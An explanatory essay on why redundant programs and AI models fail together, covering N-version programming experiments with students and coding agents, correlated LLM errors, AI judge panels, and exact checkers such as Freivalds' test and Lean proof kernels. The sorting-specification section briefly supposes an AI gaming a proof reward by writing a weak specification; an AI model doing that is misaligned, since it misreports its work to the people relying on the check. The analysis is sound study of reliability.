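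Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.0007, but the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. With independent failures, both would have failed on the same input about twice (2,297 × 936 / 1,000,000), but they did so 325 times. Over the whole collection, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the 127 expected under independence according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

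Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at the limited precision the specification required. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but other students checked for only one of these. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code could also make programs fail together, presumably because some inputs are hard to handle in several ways.

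### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly, because the student programmers had followed no strict development process and 200 tests were too few. Their own study of six flight-control programs had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

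Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a vote compares outputs, so it matters whether programs fail on the same inputs, not whether their faults look alike. The flight-control study had published no figures on these shared failures. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA group had analysed 20 programs from a development process similar to the critics' own and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

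The reply is convincing on this point, partly because the original claim was modest. Knight and Leveson concluded only that failures were not independent for this one problem, and that calculations which assume independence may overstate reliability. They didn't claim that voting was useless, and a vote of three programs failed on average about 40 times in a million tests, compared with about 700 for a single program.

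That is a 17-fold improvement, but it would have been far larger if the programs had failed independently. The 127 joint failures expected under independence, spread over 351 pairs of programs, average 0.36 per pair. A group of three programs has three pairs, so an average group would have failed about once in a million tests.

### The same job for coding agents

N-version programming remained rare outside safety-critical systems mainly because hiring 27 programmers to do one job is expensive. AI has made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are programs that let a model write, run and correct code. It used the 1986 specification, 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 admission tests.

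| In one million tests | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a three-program vote | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

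The agents' programs failed about half as often as the students', but a vote among three agent programs failed about three times as often as a vote among three student programs. The agent programs' failures overlapped much more completely than the students' did. In 121 pairs of agent programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs came from different agent systems.

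Most of the overlap comes from one geometry mistake. Several of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the failures were concentrated in two of these. Many of the agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) fit inside a circle of radius 2, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 4.25. If the given radius is 3, a program with this mistake outputs that the points don't fit.

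Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to weak points in the specification. That explanation fits two other conditions, whose wording allows two ways of comparing angles that give different results at limited precision. The mistake about circles looks more like a geometry error, as did some of the students' mistakes.

### Why voting still helped

The coding agents' failures were far from independent, yet 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. The published totals fit a pattern that explains both facts, in which eighteen programs fail on the same 419 inputs, two others both fail on 10 more, and no other failures overlap. These add up to the 429 inputs on which more than one program failed.

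A trio fails on the 419 inputs only if at least two of its members are among the 18, which is true of 5,406 trios. Another 46 trios contain both of the programs that share 10 failures. That leaves 11,844 trios with no failures, and the average over all trios is

(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 131.

Voting among three programs therefore removes any failure that only one of them has, however often it occurs, but not one that two of them share. The worst program failed 10,469 times, while no trio, including those containing that program, failed more than 419 times.

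That one program inflates the improvement from 387 failures to 131, because it accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, a single program would have failed 173 times on average. Using any of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent would also have beaten voting, since none of them failed, but the 200 admission tests could not have identified them because all 48 programs passed.

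Results from one specification give only limited support for a general claim. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models in five languages on 224 programming contest problems. They excluded problems that almost all or almost no earlier programs had solved, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. A program, or a vote of several programs, counted as correct only if it passed every remaining test for the problem.

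A single program was correct 88 per cent of the time, a vote of three 90 per cent and a vote of five 91 per cent. The researchers calculated how much voting would have gained if each program's failures had fallen on the tests at random. Voting achieved 43 per cent of that gain with three programs and 44 per cent with five. Part of the shortfall arises because some tests are harder than others. This still affects anyone who relies on the vote, because the programs fail together on hard inputs.

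The failures were also more alike than they looked. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it.

### Models that agree on wrong answers

Models also share errors when they answer questions directly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. In a collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, against the 13 per cent expected by chance.

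Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. In the larger collection, a shared developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and a shared architecture by about 8. In the smaller one, a shared developer raised it by only 2 points.

Accuracy mattered more there. The fitted model predicts 60 per cent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate. The errors of more accurate models are fewer but more alike. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, since two accurate models would then agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

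Some matches are hard to explain. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

A standard formula from survey statistics turns correlation into an effective number of votes. Record each model's result on a question as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If k models have equally variable results and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times that of a single model. For independent models it would be 1/k. The k models therefore average out their errors only as well as

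k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones would.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven developers. The main task was to read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Panels like this often judge other models' answers instead. The reference answer for each pair was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five such models would be worth 1.95, and any number of them would be worth less than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

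The panel's majority answer was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 per cent of the time. On two similar test sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs of sentences, and 9.1 per cent of those answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that about 0.02 per cent would have been wrong if the models' errors were independent.

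These sentences are often ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the crowd. That can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes even on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. Comparable panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, although that estimate comes from labels drawn at random from the same human answers that set the reference.

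A study of legal questions found a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 per cent, and three others also beat the vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

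Majority voting would help a user who had no idea which model was best, because the average model scored only 74.6 per cent. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is therefore too strong. The vote fell short of Gemini partly because the models shared errors, but also because the weakest models scored below 60 per cent and their votes counted as much as Gemini's.

### When every model is wrong

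For 98.4 per cent of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. No vote could have produced the right answer to the other 1.6 per cent, because no model had given it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this fact to derive an upper limit on accuracy. If β is the share of questions on which every model in a group is wrong (the all-wrong rate), then any scheme that picks one member's answer has an accuracy of at most 1 − β. The limit applies to majority votes, weighted votes, and routers, which choose a model for each question, but not to schemes in which a further model reads the answers and writes a new one.

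Researchers more often report the average correlation between pairs of models, but that number doesn't determine the all-wrong rate. Suppose two groups of three models, A, B and C, each answer four yes-or-no questions. The table lists which models in each group get each question wrong.

| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
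| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, every model is wrong on half the questions and every pair is wrong together on a quarter, as would be expected if the two models' errors were independent. All the correlations are therefore zero, and the formula gives three full votes for both groups. But all three models are wrong together on none of the questions in the first group and on 25 per cent of them in the second.

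The example also shows that the limit can be a poor guide to the accuracy of an actual vote. In the first group, a perfect selector could get every question right, but the majority is right on only one in four. In the second group, the majority is right on three in four, the most any selector could achieve.

Chen measured the all-wrong rate on several kinds of task, with up to 67 models from 21 providers.

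| Task | Models | Questions | All models wrong | Rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0 to 8.1) |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3 to 7.3) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6 to 17.6) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (below 3) |
| Graduate science, free answers | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2 to 22.0) |

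The best single model got 83.6 per cent of the MATH-500 questions right, so perfect selection could have added at most 11.2 percentage points. The counts are small, so the intervals are wide. Chen also left out dedicated reasoning models, which write long intermediate work before they answer, so the rates probably overstate how often the strongest systems would all fail.

A statistical model fitted to the average correlation on MATH-500 predicts that all the models will be wrong on 2.1 per cent of problems. Fitting the correlation for each pair of models separately raises the prediction to 2.3 per cent, still less than half the observed rate. The gap between the predicted and observed rates disappears for groups of two models and widens as the group grows.

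A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose a share π of questions defeats every model, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability α. For m models, the all-wrong rate is

π + (1 − π)α^m.

With π = 0.05 and α = 0.2, the rate is 8.8 per cent for two models and 5.03 per cent for five. It never drops below 5 per cent, even with 67 models. The extra models soon eliminate the chance failures, leaving only the questions that none of them can answer. These questions limit reliability in the same way as the power supply that three redundant circuits share.

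### Why multiple choice hides shared failure

The two science rows in the table use the same question set, GPQA-Diamond. When the questions were multiple-choice, at least one model answered each one correctly. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, there were 10 questions out of 79 that every model got wrong.

Guessing probably accounts for much of this. If 52 models guess at random among four options, the chance that all of them miss is about one in three million. So even on a question that no model understands, at least one model will almost always answer correctly, but nothing distinguishes that answer from the other guesses. The limit of 1 − β is then close to 100 per cent, but no realistic scheme can come near it.

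The two results aren't quite comparable, because the multiple-choice test had 52 models and the free-answer test only 18, and a smaller group is more likely to all get a question wrong. The free-answer result also depends on how strictly the answers were graded, which was done by a panel of five models. The number of questions that every model got wrong fell from 10 to 3 if an answer needed only one grader's approval, and rose to 19 if it needed all five. The free-answer figure is more relevant to people who ask chatbots questions, because they rarely supply four options.

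### What makes failures less alike

Using different models helps more than using different languages or prompts. This table shows the gain from voting in the study of contest problems, as a share of the gain expected if failures were independent. A "different" group contained at least two models, languages or prompts.

| What varied | Three programs, same | Three programs, different | Five programs, same | Five programs, different |
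|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

The gain also depends on which models are combined. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59 per cent of the possible gain with three programs and 69 per cent with five. Even so, Nogueira and colleagues found no combination more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was correct 98 per cent of the time, and the most accurate pair that included it reached 97 per cent.

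Mixing models works best when they are about equally good. Chen took six models of similar accuracy and compared votes among them with votes among repeated answers from the best one. The correlation was 0.42 between different models, making three votes worth about 1.63 independent ones, and 0.80 between repeated answers, making three votes worth about 1.15. The mixed group was more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points (1.0 to 5.0, depending on how the samples were divided). On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. When Chen formed every trio from 15 models of unequal quality, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard test and 2 points less on an easier one.

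Using models from different developers does not ensure that they fail independently. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the panel's worth from 2.18 independent votes to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the models to reason step by step also reduced it from 2.18, to 1.94. Halving the correlation to about 0.20 would make nine models worth 3.5 votes, but Kohli leaves open how to do that.

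More sophisticated ways of combining the answers helped little. Kohli tried weighting each model by its accuracy and, separately, estimating each model's typical mistakes. Neither method closed more than 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and one whose models fail independently. Chen trained several routers to predict which model would be right, and the best achieved about 9 per cent of the possible gain, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Another router, a language model that read a summary of each model's strengths, always chose the model with the best overall record.

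Finding a shared mistake and removing it can achieve much more. Knight and Leveson pointed out in 1986 that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change the design, rather than leaving it to chance whether redundant parts differ. In the experiment with coding agents, the mistake about circles appears to explain 419 of the 429 joint failures. A program with that mistake fails about 419 times in a million random tests, so 200 random admission tests have about an 8 per cent chance of catching it. One test with three points almost in a line, such as (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) with a radius of 3, would catch it every time.

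## When can an answer be checked exactly, whatever produced it?

For some tasks, such as factorising a number, a short check catches every possible mistake, including those nobody has thought of. By contrast, a test with three points almost in a line catches one known mistake about circles.

A checker is sound if it rejects every wrong answer, or misses one only with a known, tiny probability. A sound checker protects the user from wrong answers however unreliable the producer is. When the producer makes a mistake, the user has to wait for another attempt, and if no attempt succeeds, the user gets no answer.

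The false acceptance rate a checker needs depends on how often the producer is wrong. Suppose a model is wrong 99 per cent of the time, each attempt is independent, and the checker accepts one in a million wrong answers. The checker receives about 99 wrong answers for every right one, so about one accepted answer in 10,000 is wrong. With the best exact checkers, a little more work reduces the false acceptance rate as far as anyone needs.

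### Freivalds' test

Adding up the rows of a matrix product is a quick way to check it, but it misses errors that cancel out. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a version that can catch any error. To test whether AB = C, the checker picks a column r of random 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr.

Take the earlier example, where A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose somebody claims that the second row is (47, 46). The errors are +4 and −4, so the row still adds up to 93. There are four possible choices of r:

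| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 46) | fails |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 47) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | passes |

Half of the choices expose the error, and at least half do for any wrong matrix of any size. A wrong matrix has at least one wrong entry, with some nonzero error e. If every other digit of r is held fixed, changing the digit that multiplies this entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in that row by e. The difference can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two equally likely digits exposes the error.

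Twenty rounds with fresh random digits therefore miss a wrong product with probability at most 2^-20, less than one in a million. A correct product always passes if the arithmetic is exact. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, twenty rounds take about 1.5 per cent as many multiplications as computing the product the ordinary way.

This guarantee needs no model of the producer's errors, which can be common or rare, correlated, or chosen by somebody who wants to cheat. The probability comes entirely from the checker's random digits, so the only condition is that the producer can't predict them. A cheat who knew that r would be (1, 1) could use the +4 and −4 above and pass every time.

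### Checking a program one answer at a time

Freivalds' test is an early example of what Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan called program checking in 1989. Their checker takes a program and one of its answers, and may run the program on other inputs. It must almost always accept if the program is right on every input, and almost always reject if this particular answer is wrong. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to be faster than the program, which prevents it from redoing the work and repeating the program's mistakes.

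One example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs match if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A program that answers "they match" can supply the relabelling as proof, which is easy to check. The answer "they don't match" has no similar proof, so the checker tests the program instead. It picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels, and runs the program to see whether it reports that the result matches the first graph.

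If the graphs are different, a correct program's answer always agrees with the coin toss. If they match, the shuffled graph looks the same whichever one the coin selected, so the program's answer can agree with the toss only half the time. Twenty rounds again reduce the chance of a mistake to less than one in a million. Voting repeats the same question, so it can't expose an error the program makes every time. Here the checker uses new questions whose right answers are known if the original answer was right.

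### Formal proofs and the kernel

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language are much harder to check than matrix products. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use programs called proof assistants. The most popular is Lean, whose shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

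In Lean, a proof is an object that the computer can handle like a number or a list. A proof that every multiple of 4 is even works as a function. It takes a number and a proof that the number is a multiple of 4, and returns a proof that the number is even. Given 12 and a proof that 12 is a multiple of 4, it returns a proof that 12 is even. Given 10 and the same proof, Lean rejects the step because the proof is about 12. A long proof consists of a huge number of such steps.

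A small program called the kernel (unrelated to GPU kernels) checks every formal proof. Mistakes in anything else, including the software that helps people write proofs and any AI that writes them, can't make a false theorem pass. Until recently, writing the proofs was the hard part. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

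### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude, as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct one day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog.

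They could do this in a day because nobody had to follow the argument. They had to rule out only a few ways in which a formal proof can mislead:

| What could have gone wrong | How the community checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement doesn't mean the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, which was already in Mathlib |
| The library proves some other statement | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
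| The library doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| A kernel accepts an invalid step | Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, checked the export |
| Malicious code in the library interferes with the check | The kernels ran on the exported proof, which contains no code that could run |

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, describes a separate check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He compiled all 175,187 files and listed the axioms behind the main theorems, which also cover a more general form of the hypothesis. The official kernel accepted every file, and a second kernel, nanoda, accepted all 1.5 million definitions and theorems that the results depend on. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about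 76,000 lines, also written with Claude, which passed six kernels in a five-hour run.

The explanation is taking longer. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but doesn't yet fully prove any of them. So mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true before they could explain why, which would be very unusual for a proof on paper.

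Checking an answer can still take a lot of computing power. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician recounts that when Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Some Lean projects are already several times larger than that proof.

### What people had to trust

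Anyone who accepts the result still trusts three things: the axioms, the kernels and the formal statement.

The axioms are the least worrying. The proof uses only Lean's three standard ones. One lets a proof choose an element from each set in a collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for choosing. Another treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, and the third lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become one fraction. Logicians have shown how to interpret Lean's rules in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so a contradiction in these axioms would cast doubt on much more of mathematics than the Riemann hypothesis.

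Kernels, like other programs, have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you halve a number when it is even, triple it and add 1 when it is odd, and keep repeating this, you always reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the official Lean kernel accepted the disproof because it failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted it, because of a different bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the problem.

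Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that a second kernel helps (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted, and he compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's observation could still be right, because these bugs were found by looking for them and not through false proofs in circulation. But they show that the two kernels have different weaknesses.

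Independence gives less protection among proof-checking kernels than among GPUs. A worn GPU's errors aren't selected to recur on other GPUs, but someone trying to pass off a false proof can search for an input that defeats every kernel at once. The Collatz file did this by combining two unrelated bugs. Adding a third kernel, lean4lean, to the vote wouldn't have helped, because its author had copied the part of the official kernel's design that contained the bug.

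Proving the checker correct deals with implementation bugs more directly. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the origin of con-leche, a kernel with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. This is slightly circular, but a mistake would matter only if con-leche had a flaw and the official kernel had also wrongly accepted its proof.

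Even a proved kernel relies on the compiler that turned it into machine code and on the software it runs on. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way. Both kernels checked the Riemann proof. A flipped bit could also make a kernel accept a bad step, but this is very unlikely to happen at the same point on many different machines.

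The display can mislead too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean putting check marks beside a few lines of nonsense. The bug was in the code that extracts pieces of text, not in the kernel. Anyone who exports the proof and runs the kernels separately, as the community did for the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't need to rely on the check marks.

### When the formal statement is wrong

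A proof assistant's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what people had in mind, so the statement is the remaining thing to trust.

Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Somebody could write this in Lean for all natural numbers a, b and c. The statement would look right and Lean would accept it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

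People usually notice this kind of mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement with a sound kernel. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, since it may be true and easy to prove. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 results with such code and finds that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily think that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

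The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable case. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, added its formal statement to Mathlib well before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the statement to suit the argument. The statement is also short, because Mathlib already contained the zeta function.

Other statements are much harder to read. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The company Axiom has proved it in Lean, but its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. In mid-November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. The proof does rule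 out some mistakes. If a definition had accidentally left out one of the groups, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false, so Axiom could not have proved it. But a definition loose enough to let in extra groups would only make the theorem easier to prove.

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time, when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's formal proof, in Lean, doesn't correspond to its written one. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve.

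Their objection matters to readers who want to learn from the written argument, because checked code doesn't guarantee that the argument has no gaps. The objection doesn't undermine a theorem whose formal statement is right, since any valid proof of that statement is enough. The impossibility result is about all possible texts, so two experts may still agree on what one particular sentence means, as they evidently can for the Riemann hypothesis.

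### Programs that come with a proof

The same kernel can check a proof that a program meets its specification. Such a proof covers every input, whereas the 200 admission tests in the N-version experiments let through programs that failed hundreds of times in a million tests. The weak point is again the specification, which can easily be too loose, even for a task as simple as sorting a list of numbers.

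Requiring a sorting program's output to be in order is not enough, because a program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement: an empty list has no numbers out of order. The table adds one requirement at a time and, for the input list 3, 1, 1, gives a wrong output that meets all the requirements so far.

| Requirement added | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The numbers are in order | the empty list |
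| The output is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in the output is also in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every number in the input is also in the output | 1, 3, 3 |
| Each number appears as often as in the input | none |

Only the last version forces the program to return 1, 1, 3. A kernel would accept a correct proof for any of the five versions, including a proof that the empty-list program meets the first one. If an AI writes the program, the specification and the proof, and is rewarded for getting a proof accepted, writing a weak specification is the easiest way to succeed.

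Whether a specification is strong enough also depends on the job. Suppose a company sorts invoices by date and needs those with the same date to stay in their original order. The full specification above, applied to dates, allows a program to change that order, and it sets no limit on the program's running time.

Con-leche has a similar gap. Its proof establishes that everything it accepts is consistent with set theory, but a kernel that rejected every proof would also meet that requirement. As practical evidence that con-leche is useful, de Moura cites that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Proving that a checker accepts only sound proofs matters more than proving that it is useful, because wrongly accepting a proof can be a disaster, while wrongly rejecting one is an inconvenience.

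### Models that prove their own answers

Lean's kernel works for any theorem, but a simpler task can have a much simpler checker. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed program, the verifier, that the answer is right. People write the verifier and prove that it is sound. In general, the verifier can send the model questions over several rounds, as in the test with shuffled graphs.

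In their experiment, a small model finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6. As proof, the model supplies two whole numbers, here −1 and 3, and the verifier checks three things:

1. 6 divides 84.
2. 6 divides 30.
3. −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

The first two checks show that 6 is a common divisor. Any other common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide −1 × 84 + 3 × 30, which is 6, so none can be larger. An answer of 3 would pass the first two checks, but no pair of whole numbers could pass the third, because adding whole-number multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6. The verifier's false acceptance rate is therefore exactly zero.

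Amit and colleagues tried several ways of training the model and tested each version on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The last model is slightly less accurate than the first but can be the better choice. The first model gives about two wrong answers in 1,000, and a user can't tell which they are. With the last model, a user gets no answer to about 40 questions in 1,000, including about 26 that the model got right, but can rely on all the other answers.

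The soundness guarantee holds for every question and for any model, even one that has unlimited computing power and has read the verifier's code. The rate at which the model produces acceptable proofs is only an average over questions like those in the test. If users start asking about different numbers, that rate may fall to zero, but the verifier will still reject wrong answers, a protection the usual accuracy figure doesn't offer.

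Euclid's algorithm already finds greatest common divisors exactly, so the experiment matters as a demonstration for harder tasks. It is a limited one, because each task needed its own model and verifier. In theory, a suitable verifier exists for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, but producing the proof may take an impractical amount of computation. The third row of the table has had more practical influence, because rewarding a model when a fixed program accepts its answer has since become a common way to train large language models.

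### Which tasks have exact checkers

An exact checker needs a specification, and some evidence that a program can test against it. Many tasks have both only in part.

| Task | What an exact check can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying matrices | The product is right | Nothing |
| Drawing up a timetable | No teacher has two classes at once | Whether a better timetable exists |
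| Proving a theorem | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what people intended |
| Writing a program | It meets the specification on every input | Anything the specification omits |
| Summarising a report | The quotations and figures appear in the report | Whether the summary is fair and covers the main points |
| Diagnosing an illness | The suggested dose is within the permitted range | Whether the patient has the illness |
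| Giving advice | The arithmetic is right | Whether the advice is good |

The last three tasks lack an exact checker for different reasons. A diagnosis is right or wrong, as is an answer about Kalai's birthday, but neither follows from axioms. A doctor has to examine the patient or order a test, and tests can be wrong too. Nobody has a precise specification of a good summary, and two careful editors might disagree about what to leave out. Good advice depends on what the person wants and on events that haven't happened yet.

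Asking a model for more evidence can make part of a task exactly checkable. Suppose a tenant asks whether a lease allows subletting. A system can require the model to quote the relevant clause, and a simple program can confirm that the lease contains those exact words. A person or another model still has to judge whether the clause means what the model claims and whether another clause overrides it.

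## What happens when the checker makes mistakes?

A person or a model that judges whether a lease clause supports an answer will sometimes be wrong, and so will a set of tests for a program. Many AI systems still use such checkers the way networks use retransmission. The system generates an answer, checks it, and tries again if the checker rejects it. How much this helps depends on the checker's error rates and on how often the model generating the answers is right.

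### How often an accepted answer is right

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. The checker accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, its false acceptance rate. An attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability pt and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. The probability that an accepted answer is right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

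If a hard question has p = 0.1 and the checker has t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, then in 1,000 attempts the model gives 100 right answers, of which the checker accepts 95, and 900 wrong ones, of which it accepts 45. Only 95 of the 140 accepted answers, or 68 per cent, are right. If the checker were as good as a 16-bit checksum, with t = 1 and f = 1/65,536, more than 99.98 per cent of accepted answers would be right.

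Further attempts don't raise either figure. They only make it more likely that the checker accepts something:

| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86.0% |
| 10 | 52.8% | 25.0% | 22.1% |
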